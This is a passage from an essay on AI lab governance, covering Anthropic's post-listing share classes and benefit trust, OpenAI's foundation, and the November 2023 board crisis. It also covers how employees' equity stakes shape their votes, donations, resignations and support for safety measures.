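| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | None |
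| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders gained most from the change. Before the listing, according to loops, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders now decide the election of all three through their Class F share. Razavi was still a director in October, but investors as a group no longer have the right to elect a director of their own.

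Class F is a single share that new stock issues can't dilute. The founders vote it by majority, so four of the seven are enough while all of them remain. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as Class A's. Ordinary shareholders then decide the result, so a deadlock among the founders is the most likely way for outside investors to gain real influence.

The founders' control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. When only three are left, two of them can cast 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg points out that they can keep this power even after giving away 98% of their shares. Founders could therefore have a great deal of control with very little money at stake, though at present they also have a lot of money at stake.

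Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. In any one year, hostile shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors they elect.

The trust's four seats have not given it a secure majority. Its appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026 brought the number of directors it had chosen to four of seven. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the certificate in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could decide the outcome if the two groups voted against each other. The trust could regain its majority by filling the seat.

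Anthropic promises that the trustees have no financial stake, but this promise does not cover the directors they elect. Those directors may well receive shares as part of their pay, as directors at other companies often do.

### How a decision reaches the staff

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls the matters Class E votes on "specified protections". The technology news site TechCrunch reported in more detail what triggers a vote, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarized that report in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

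When the trust chooses someone for a "designated" seat among its four board seats, or removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. Employees have no vote if the committee approves the decision or if the trust removes a director for misconduct.

This seems to describe one designated seat. If so, it is the deciding seat, because the founders' share determines three of the others and the trust controls the remaining three without interference. This fits the tie-breaking role that Business Standard described. The staff's power covers only one director, but it could settle which side has a majority on the board.

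Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choices. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates, but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's formal control therefore allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

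Class E shares go only to current employees other than the co-founders. Former employees and investors therefore have no Class E vote, however many ordinary shares they hold. A new employee may vote on the future of a board whose decisions she has barely seen, though Anthropic could require a minimum period of service.

Published accounts of the mechanism don't specify the weight of each employee's vote or the majority required, and both would make a large difference. If each of the roughly 5,300 employees had one vote and a simple majority were enough, about 2,650 could decide the matter. If votes were proportional to holdings, early employees would have much more influence. By outside estimates, 600 employees, or 11% of the staff, hold more than $100 million each. Together they own at least $60 billion of the staff's $232 billion, or more than a quarter. According to Broccardo, Hart and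 Zingales's theory, these employees would also need to care the most about other people to vote against their own financial interest.

The required majority matters just as much. If 55% of the staff oppose the trust's candidate, they can block the candidate under a simple-majority rule, but not if blocking takes two-thirds of the staff. If the candidate instead needs two-thirds support to take the seat, just over a third of the staff can keep it empty, and a vacancy may suit the chief executive if he still breaks ties.

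The process can only weaken the trust. Employees can't call a vote if they think the trust has chosen somebody too friendly to investors, and the trust can't appeal to the staff when managers ignore its directors. Building society members could at least force a non-binding motion onto the ballot, whereas Anthropic's staff can vote only when a committee asks them to.

There are decent reasons for such a check. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees who choose their own successors could become complacent or fall under someone's influence, and staff are better placed than most people to notice. A formal vote on one seat is also less drastic than threatening to resign, which is how OpenAI's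 employees got their way in 2023.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz seems right that they can for the designated seat, but the founders have less power here than his reading suggests. Their 50.1% doesn't count when the trust elects its directors. They can influence the result only through the nominating committee, where one of them sits, and through their standing with the staff. If the other committee members sided with the trust, the committee could approve the trust's candidate without a staff vote.

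The board would normally appoint the committee. Four loyal directors could presumably keep it friendly to the trust, but three could not count on doing so, since the chief executive may have the casting vote. The trust is therefore most vulnerable when its seat is empty, which is also when it must propose the kind of candidate the committee can refuse.

If the dispute did reach the staff, the founders would have a good chance of winning. Building society members tended to follow their boards, and Anthropic's employees would hear from founders who hired many of them and from trustees most have probably never met. According to Phoenix's summary, employees who back the board have enough votes to defeat the trust over a director's seat.

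Equity holders would also have a financial reason to vote against the trust's candidate if the candidate wanted to slow the company down, though a weaker one than in a vote on a safety measure itself. For the employee with $3 million in shares from the earlier example, a measure that lowered the share price by 10% would cost $300,000. If electing the candidate raised the chance of that measure by 20 percentage points, the expected cost to her would be $60,000. That figure is a guess, because she can't know how a director will vote in future crises.

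She might also care a good deal about the candidate's competence. Staff who vote against the trust may think it has picked the wrong person to protect safety, so their vote would not show that they had put money first.

### Can shareholders still end the trust?

The "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter described appears to have remained in place after the listing. According to Phoenix's October account, using it requires 85% of ordinary stockholders. The trust can also wind itself up with the board's approval. The 85% rule may apply only after the founders' control ends, since the account mentions it while explaining what happens then, though stockholders had a similar power from the beginning.

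The founders could probably come close to blocking such a vote with their ordinary shares alone. The seven own about 1.7 billion shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion, so the founders own about 10%. If Google's stake, Amazon's maximum of 12% and the fund's shares are all non-voting Class N, the founders hold around 14% of Class A. They need just over 15% to block a vote that requires 85%. The shares Anthropic sold at its listing will have reduced the 14% slightly, but employees' vested shares should easily make up the difference.

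Outsiders who wanted to end the trust against the founders' wishes would thus need nearly all the remaining votes. With the founders' support, they would still need about 83% of the other votes. Low turnout would make this harder only if the rule requires 85% of all shares in existence, rather than 85% of the votes cast. In that case, even a unanimous vote would fail if holders of only 80% of the shares took part.

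This protection may weaken with time. Class N shares turn into Class A when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a sale of Google's whole stake would create billions of new voting shares and cut the founders' portion to about 12%. Once the founders have given away the 80% of their equity they pledged, they will own perhaps 3% of Class A, and the charities that receive the rest may sell it. Employees will also keep selling. In twenty years a few index funds and pension managers could hold most of the votes that decide whether the trust survives, although the 85% threshold would still be very hard to reach.

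For now, the listing has made the failsafe much harder to use than it was when Stein-Perlman criticized it. His complaint about secrecy holds up better, because the exact wording of the trust agreement determines which shares count. Anthropic could settle most of the argument by making that wording easy to find.

### Why Class E does not remove the money

Class E shares have no economic rights, so a holder can't sell them for a profit or collect a dividend. Like the trustees' votes, they give the staff who hold them no financial stake in the outcome. But nearly all of these staff also own ordinary shares, or options and awards that will become ordinary shares, so they still have a financial stake when they vote.

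Because of this separation, a wealthy employee can't buy extra Class E votes, and if each person has one vote, her wealth doesn't increase her influence. An outside investor can't gain a vote by buying a departing engineer's shares. Limiting the vote to current staff excludes former employees, who may have a lot of money in the company and no job to lose. But it also excludes people who left because they were worried about safety, who may be the most willing to vote for the trust.

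Giving each employee one vote doesn't change their motives. One employee may have $200,000 in shares and another $200 million, so the second has a thousand times as much to lose if the price falls. Only those who have sold or given away all their shares would vote as disinterestedly as a trustee. John Lewis's staff, who had no shares to sell, came closer to this, but even some of them wanted the company listed on the stock market.

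The shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price, but they are Class N shares, which carry almost no votes. The fund therefore can't use its stake to defend the mission, nor can the charities it might support use their stakes to demand a higher share price.

The company's suppliers are formally in a similar position. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing. Broadcom, a chipmaker that supplies computing equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, bought about $1 billion. These partners have little need of votes, because a lender's conditions can restrict a company more tightly than a shareholder's motion. Anthropic could still ask Google for another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. But Anthropic expected to keep about $117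 billion from its share sales, so for some time it should be able to refuse terms it dislikes.

### Dropping public benefit status

Equity holders could also leave the trust in place but remove the purpose it is meant to protect. A public benefit corporation can become an ordinary company by amending its charter. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the voting shares. Since August 2020 it has applied its general rule on charter amendments, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A company can set a higher threshold for itself.

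Under the default rule, Anthropic's founders could form a shareholder majority on their own with their single Class F share. But the board would still have to propose the change, which takes four of its seven votes, so the founders' three directors would need the support of at least one of the trust's. The trust can therefore block the change as long as its seats are full and its directors vote together. Anthropic's charter may well require more than the default, since Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

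The trust and the public benefit purpose therefore reinforce each other. KSL notes that even if someone indifferent to the mission obtained the Class T share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions. But if that person could elect a board that proposed deleting those provisions, and a majority of shareholders agreed, the provisions would offer little protection.

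xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already given up its benefit status. Musk's team set it up in March 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, so Nevada's law governed the change and not Delaware's. By May 2024 the company had dropped the status. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. The public learned of it only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the company's state filings.

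There is no public record of who at xAI voted for the change or what reasons they gave, so the change is not evidence that xAI's equity holders wanted more money. It does show how little notice a private company has to give. At a listed company such as Anthropic, the board would have to explain the proposal to shareholders in advance, and the press would read it. Public notice can't stop an override that has enough votes, but it would give trustees, staff and regulators time to object.

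### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

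OpenAI's foundation, the company's largest "safety" shareholder, has only a quarter of the stock but holds a separate power to appoint and remove every director of the business. Without that power, the other shareholders could normally outvote it. With it in place, Microsoft and the employees could together hold nearly three-quarters of the shares and still not elect a single director. At Anthropic, equity holders choose three of the seven directors, through the founders' share.

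The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is registered, could object to the reorganization because they supervise charities. They let it go ahead on conditions. One condition was that directors of the business must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the balancing duty that usually applies in a public benefit corporation. The rule is strong when a question plainly concerns safety, but directors may first have to agree that it does. One director could see a decision to launch a product before a rival as a matter of safety, while another sees it as business strategy.

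The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee kept the power to demand changes, and can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic has not publicly given its trust any power that direct, and the trust has to work through the directors it elects. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't clearly establish who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

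At OpenAI, Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the first decision on a release, after an internal group has assessed the risks. To stop a release that has been approved this way, the committee has to overrule that decision, which takes good information and the nerve to halt a launch that thousands of colleagues have been working towards.

The attorneys general also wanted some of the foundation's directors to be independent of the business. Most of the directors sit on both boards, so they appoint themselves to the business's board. The conditions require the committee's chair, a position held by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board. The foundation had a year to find at least one more director who did the same. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee.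 Christiano attends the business's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

Two directors can't outvote the rest of the foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" with so many directors on both boards.

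The foundation's own stake adds to this difficulty. At the $1.2 trillion valuation that OpenAI was discussing in September 2026, a 26% stake would be worth about $312 billion, though new investment may have diluted the holding. A safety measure that cut the share price by 10% would cost the foundation about $31 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. No director would lose that money personally, but a conscientious one might hesitate longer over it than over a loss to Microsoft, because she could tell herself that the profits from a launch would save lives. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the company, so its trustees don't face this temptation.

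Delaware law generally requires OpenAI's shareholders to approve a merger, a sale of most of the company's assets or a change to the charter. The board, which the foundation chooses, normally has to act first in each case, so shareholders can block some of the board's proposals but can't easily force a change it opposes. The law also gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would damage its special rights. If the foundation's power over directors is attached to a separate class, the foundation should be able to block an amendment that would weaken that power.

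The directors may be the weaker point. If the foundation's board came to see its powers as an obstacle to the company's success, it could appoint like-minded directors and ask the attorneys general to relax the conditions. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility in June that OpenAI would seek to modify the agreement. The attorneys general, who are elected politicians with many other demands on them, would then have to decide whether to resist. Still, none of them owns shares in the company, and employees and investors cannot vote them out at a shareholders' meeting.

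OpenAI's employees appear to have nothing like Anthropic's Class E. They vote as ordinary shareholders, alongside much larger investors, and can't reject a director the foundation has chosen. They formally have less power over the mission than Anthropic's staff do. But the charter in force in 2023 gave them no vote on who sat on the board, and most of the directors who dismissed Altman still agreed to leave within five days.

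## What lab employees and founders with equity have done

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign. Employees had no vote on who ran the company, but the letter is the closest any staff has come so far to voting on a board that existed to protect a mission. However, the signatures were public, and people had only a weekend to decide.

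### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In public, the board said little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

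The directors had other reasons for firing Altman. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner later testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including Altman's resistance to their oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The jury rejected Musk's claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The trial produced the best evidence of what people were thinking in 2023, though the witnesses had had two and a half years to settle on accounts that flattered them.

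Staff knew almost none of this when they wrote to the board on the Monday. In their letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces, they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and warned that they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, where Microsoft had promised them all jobs. They also complained that the board had told managers it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Sutskever also signed, although he had helped make the decision the staff were protesting.

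The directors at first planned to test whether staff would really quit, while investors looked for legal ways to force the board to back down. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) attributed both points to people close to the talks. By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Microsoft helped the staff achieve this. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had feared a mass departure and had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from going to Google or to Musk, Courthouse News reported. He and his colleagues also discussed 14 possible new directors for OpenAI and vetoed at least two of them, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described these as suggestions. Microsoft had no vote on the board's membership, but its money,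 computers and 770 job offers gave it influence.

Whether this overrode the mission depends on how one defines the commitment. The nonprofit kept legal control of the business. But most of the directors who had used that control lost their seats for doing so, and the new board approved the 2025 restructuring.

### What staff stood to lose

When the board fired Altman, Thrive Capital and perhaps other investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the deal would almost certainly fall through unless Altman returned.

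Best of AI, summarizing Business Insider's interviews with staff, gives typical pay as $300,000 or more in salary plus $2 million in equity over four years. Equity granted on those terms when the company was worth $29 billion would have been worth nearly $6 million at the new price, including the unvested part, and the employee could lose all of it if the company collapsed.

Employees lost nothing immediately by signing the letter, since they said only that they "may" resign. Resigning would have been expensive. Microsoft's offer to match their pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would cover lost equity, according to Wccftech. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* guessed that it would, with packages above $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce,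 had also offered to match the full cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Even so, few staff wanted to go. A former employee quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

One signature among more than 700 was very unlikely to change the result. An employee who took that into account would have given her equity little weight when deciding whether to sign, but most of the volunteers in Shayo and Harel's voting experiment did not discount money by the chance that their vote would matter. The letter was also public, unlike a secret ballot, so colleagues could see who hadn't signed, as could Altman if he came back.

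### Why they signed

One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Business Insider also reported that long-serving employees, who had the most equity, drafted the letter. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, and nobody has published a breakdown of signatures by size of holding. Brockman said about 95% of staff signed (*OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*), so many people with small stakes must have signed as well.

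Fear that the company would collapse better explains why nearly everyone signed. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed, said that otherwise there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sutskever testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. The fear was plausible. Sutskever recalled in a deposition that the board had talked that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's management, until practical obstacles ended the discussion.

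Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, when the company was worth about $850 billion. If he held the same share of the company in November 2023, his stake was worth roughly $700 million then, though his share may have changed since. He put that money at risk by voting to dismiss Altman, which is hard to explain if he cared mainly about money. But he also said he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, so he may not have seen the risk. When asked, he said he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend.

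Others signed for the sake of the mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AI more capable than humans, told the jury she had feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Piedmont Exedra reports that the choice of new directors also worried her.

Her testimony points to the main problem with reading the letter as a vote for money. Once staff believed that the company would not survive without Altman, an employee who cared only about her shares and one who cared only about safety had the same reason to sign. Nobody offered them a working OpenAI that was safer but worth less, the choice that would have told the two apart.

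Peer pressure probably explains some of the other signatures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, reported pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should go but did not sign, partly because the letter didn't ask for an independent replacement. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8* that a large portion of those who did not sign had left within six months. He thinks that at best they felt unwelcome or had come to see their work as harmful. Toner has said that many employees were afraid to cross Altman. Such pressure grows as more people sign, so it explains the last few hundred signatures more easily than the first.

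Loyalty also played a part. Brockman describes employees cancelling their Thanksgiving plans and packing into back gardens to make speeches. The directors did little to win staff over. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes one director's later explanation that the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Staff needed to hear the reasons that weekend. Nadella said he never got a clear explanation either. Sutskever told the court that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice.

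Fear of collapse was probably the most widely shared motive. Money made a collapse more frightening, and the board's silence left staff no reason to accept that risk. Executives they knew were urging them to sign, and staff followed them much as building society members had followed their boards. The episode is strong evidence that staff can defeat a mission board, and to that extent it fits the superstakeholder argument. But the board never told staff of a particular safety measure, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would vote on one.

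### The price of speaking after leaving

In May 2024 journalists disclosed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, and the agreement barred signers from revealing that it existed. Staff could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, so former employees who kept theirs still depended on OpenAI's goodwill to sell it.

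Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had refused to sign when he left that spring. He said that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and that he expected to lose it.

OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the disclosure. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI removed it and told former employees that it would not enforce the promises they had made. Kokotajlo kept his equity. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, another former researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a rival, but people don't lightly make false statements to a court.

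Nobody knows how many departing employees signed, because the agreement required silence. Researchers who study stock options and whistleblowing usually have to guess why an employee said nothing. In this case, the contract stated what employees would lose by speaking, and the company presumably expected that to keep them quiet. Kokotajlo's refusal is evidence that it didn't work on everyone.

Kokotajlo then helped organize a public letter in June 2024 in which current and former lab employees asked for a right to warn about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that, according to some employees, Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that other agreements still kept the group from saying more. The group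 may also have had little more to tell.

### Asking the government to act

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems are used to build better ones. Slower progress could reduce the value of their shares, so the letter is evidence that equity does not make staff oppose all restraint.

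They risked very little by signing, though. Suppose that pacing would reduce a lab's share price by 10%, and that one more signature raises the chance of pacing by 1 in 100,000. A signatory with $10 million in shares then loses $10 on average. Some may have worried about annoying their managers, but being one of 1,100 signatories made them much less conspicuous. The pacing they asked for would also bind every company. An employee can support a rule that slows all the labs and still vote against one that slows only her own, because only the second lets rivals overtake it.

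In 2025, former OpenAI staff asked California's attorney general to block the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, as Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Those who still held equity were opposing a change likely to make it more valuable.

### Donations against the company's president

Political donors give up money regardless of the outcome. Brockman and his wife each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI rules it considers harmful to innovation. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees responded by giving more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules.

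The most disputed race was the June 2026 primary of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law imposing safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and he narrowly lost. Sixteen OpenAI employees had given him a total of $86,000. Seventeen OpenAI employees, possibly including some of the same people, gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a candidate in California. OpenAI's leaders had opposed his bill to regulate AI labs. Mission Local compiled both donation totals from federal filings.

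Most of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer, who gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, $200,000 to a fund supporting Bores and $28,000 directly to three candidates. He told reporters that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. He called the donation an easy decision because Guardrails Alliance was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires. His wealth isn't public. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, another long-serving employee, acknowledged in court that he had a stake worth more than $10 million. If Cerón Uribe has about as much, he gave away about 4% of it.

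The other donors gave about $5,000 each, which is small compared with their likely wealth but more than the $600 expected cost of a vote for safety in the earlier example. If people instead vote as though the outcome depended on them, their donations should be compared with the full $300,000. Of the OpenAI donors named so far, only Cerón Uribe has given that much.

Anthropic's staff gave larger sums. Five of them gave a total of $2.2 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards, and a sixth, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to a fund supporting Bores. These donations are good evidence that some staff will give money to support stricter regulation. But their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also given $1 million to Public First, so the donations are poor evidence that staff would defy the founders. The OpenAI donors did oppose their president in public,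 and the company told Mission Local that employees were free to do so.

### Leaving, and joining

Resigning usually costs more than signing a letter, because leavers forfeit their unvested equity. An employee on OpenAI's typical 2023 package who left after two years would have forfeited equity worth $1 million at its original price. By May 2026, OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to $852 billion. If the equity was granted at the $86 billion valuation, the forfeited part would now be worth nearly $10 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

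Many people accepted that kind of loss. Campbell testified that OpenAI had closed both of its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her team left rather than take another job there. Some of them may have left for reasons unrelated to safety. In July 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. He would have kept any vested shares, which he could sell on the stock market, so he probably lost less than an equally well-paid employee of a private lab would.

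A new job can make up for the equity an employee loses by resigning. Markov went to Anthropic. Anthropic's seven founders had also left OpenAI, where they thought development had become reckless, and each now holds shares worth about $23 billion. They couldn't have counted on that in 2021, so leaving was still a risk. But a skilled researcher who resigns over safety today can expect competing offers, some from labs whose equity may grow faster than the equity she gave up.

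Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. When a reader pressed him about the conflict of interest, he agreed that it was real. He wrote that staff who favour safety over commercial success may lose money by it, especially leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He added that the money could bias their judgment of the risks or make them want something that is not best for the world.

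Carlsmith still planned to accept the equity. He wrote that the sum was "enough that I don't turn it down casually", and his reasons included donations, security, freedom in his later career and help for his family. He also pointed out that a cash salary can make people afraid to cause trouble. He intended to keep thinking about the decision after he started work, and to sell or give up the equity if he changed his mind.

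If Anthropic offered him anything like OpenAI's typical 2023 package, refusing would have cost him about $2 million at first and several times that by the time of the listing. Explaining himself in public brought him only some criticism. His account is useful because few people in his position admit to personal motives. It also suggests that understanding the conflict doesn't make people avoid it. A promise to reconsider becomes harder to keep as the shares vest and rise in value, and meanwhile the holder may come to see the company's risks differently.

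### Anthropic delays a training run

Founders have much more to lose than their staff. On 30 November 2026, days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

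The delay's cost to each founder is uncertain but can be roughly bounded. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors expect a return of 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.2% of its value. A founder with $23.3 billion in shares would lose about $270 million. Unless a rival uses the delay to win customers permanently, the true loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling its existing products and continue its research.

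In *Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. If profits were delayed by only that long, each founder would lose about $16 million. Since the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, each founder's family would bear about $3 million of that loss, compared with $54 million in the other case.

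No shareholder vote or public scandal forced the founders to do this, so it is evidence that people with billions at stake will accept some cost for safety. It was easier because Anthropic had already sold its shares to the public, so the announcement could not reduce what it raised, and because the founders' 50.1% of the votes protected them from unhappy investors. The announcement may also have helped Amodei argue for laws that would make rival labs wait. A delay that postpones danger by a few days doesn't show what the founders would do if safety required them to stop for a year, which, calculated the same way, would cost each of them more than $2 billion.

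### From these acts to a vote

The table sets out the estimates. Those for the July letter, the resignation and the delay depend on the assumptions already given.

| Act | Likely cost to the person |
|---|---|
| Signing OpenAI's letter, November 2023 | Almost nothing, and refusing may have cost more |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, 2024 | $1.7 million at risk, nothing lost in the end |
| Signing the pacing letter, July 2026 | About $10 on average, plus any trouble at work |
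| Typical donation by an OpenAI employee, 2025–26 | About $5,000 |
| Cerón Uribe's donations | At least $428,000 |
| Resigning from OpenAI halfway through a typical package | $1 million at the original price, less whatever a new employer pays |
| Carlsmith's public account, 2025 | Nothing, since he planned to keep the equity |
| Anthropic's training delay, for each founder | $16 million to $270 million before donations |

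Almost everyone took part in the acts that required the least sacrifice, but only a few people gave up a lot. The donations and refusals on record show only that some staff would accept a financial loss for the sake of a safety rule. If a thousand employees had each given $400,000 to oppose their leaders, it would be reasonable to expect a majority to vote for such a rule.

The July letter is the best guide to how many employees might support safety measures, but its signatories chose themselves. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed. Even if all 1,100 signatories had worked there, about four-fifths of the staff would not have signed, though some of those people may agree with the letter but dislike petitions. A committed minority of that size would still matter. If all 1,100 were certain to vote for a safety measure, it would need only 37% of the other employees to win a simple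 majority. In reality the signatories came from several companies, so each lab has fewer of them.

Resignations make that minority smaller. Kokotajlo, Campbell and Turner acted on their concerns about how their employers were using or developing AI, and none could now vote in a staff ballot at the lab they left. Each departure removes a likely vote for caution, and the lab may hire a replacement who joins for the shares.

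## Safeguards that separate financial stakes from mission decisions

If a lab's most cautious employees keep resigning, it can't rely on the consciences of those who stay, but it can change what its people own, who votes on the mission, or how much agreement is needed to override it. Few labs have tried these changes for long, so much of the evidence again comes from other organizations.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

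AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in equity, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe may therefore lose a lot of money. *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes paying these people in cash instead.

No lab is known to have replaced its evaluators' equity with cash pay. The best evidence for doing so is Shayo and Harel's voting experiment, in which people with nothing to gain voted far more fairly than those with money at stake. An evaluator on a cash salary could still lose her job, but she would no longer lose money directly if the share price fell.

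Readers of the post raised several objections, including the cost. One estimated that a mid-level engineer earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand such employees would cost about $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. Replacing the equity of 100 evaluators would cost about $60 million a year, or about 0.05% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales.

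Hiring is a harder problem, because cash doesn't gain value as the company grows. A candidate who expects a lab's shares to rise as OpenAI's have since 2023 will regard $1 million in cash as a pay cut. The lab may end up with evaluators who couldn't get the better-paid jobs.

It is also unclear who counts as an evaluator. Company leaders probably have more influence over risk decisions than anyone with "safety" in their job title, and researchers' pay would have to change when they moved between teams. One reader wanted to take profit-based equity away from all technical and policy staff. Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI was safely making the world much better. That would reward the right result, but someone would have to decide when it had happened.

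A different objection is that equity makes a warning more credible. If an evaluator's own shares will fall when she recommends halting a launch, her colleagues may take her more seriously, and they may feel more loyalty to someone who is paid the way they are. Another reader replied that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how much money someone lost by making it. Even the person who raised the objection favoured cash on balance. That seems right, because the loss that makes a warning persuasive may also lead an evaluator to talk herself out of giving it.

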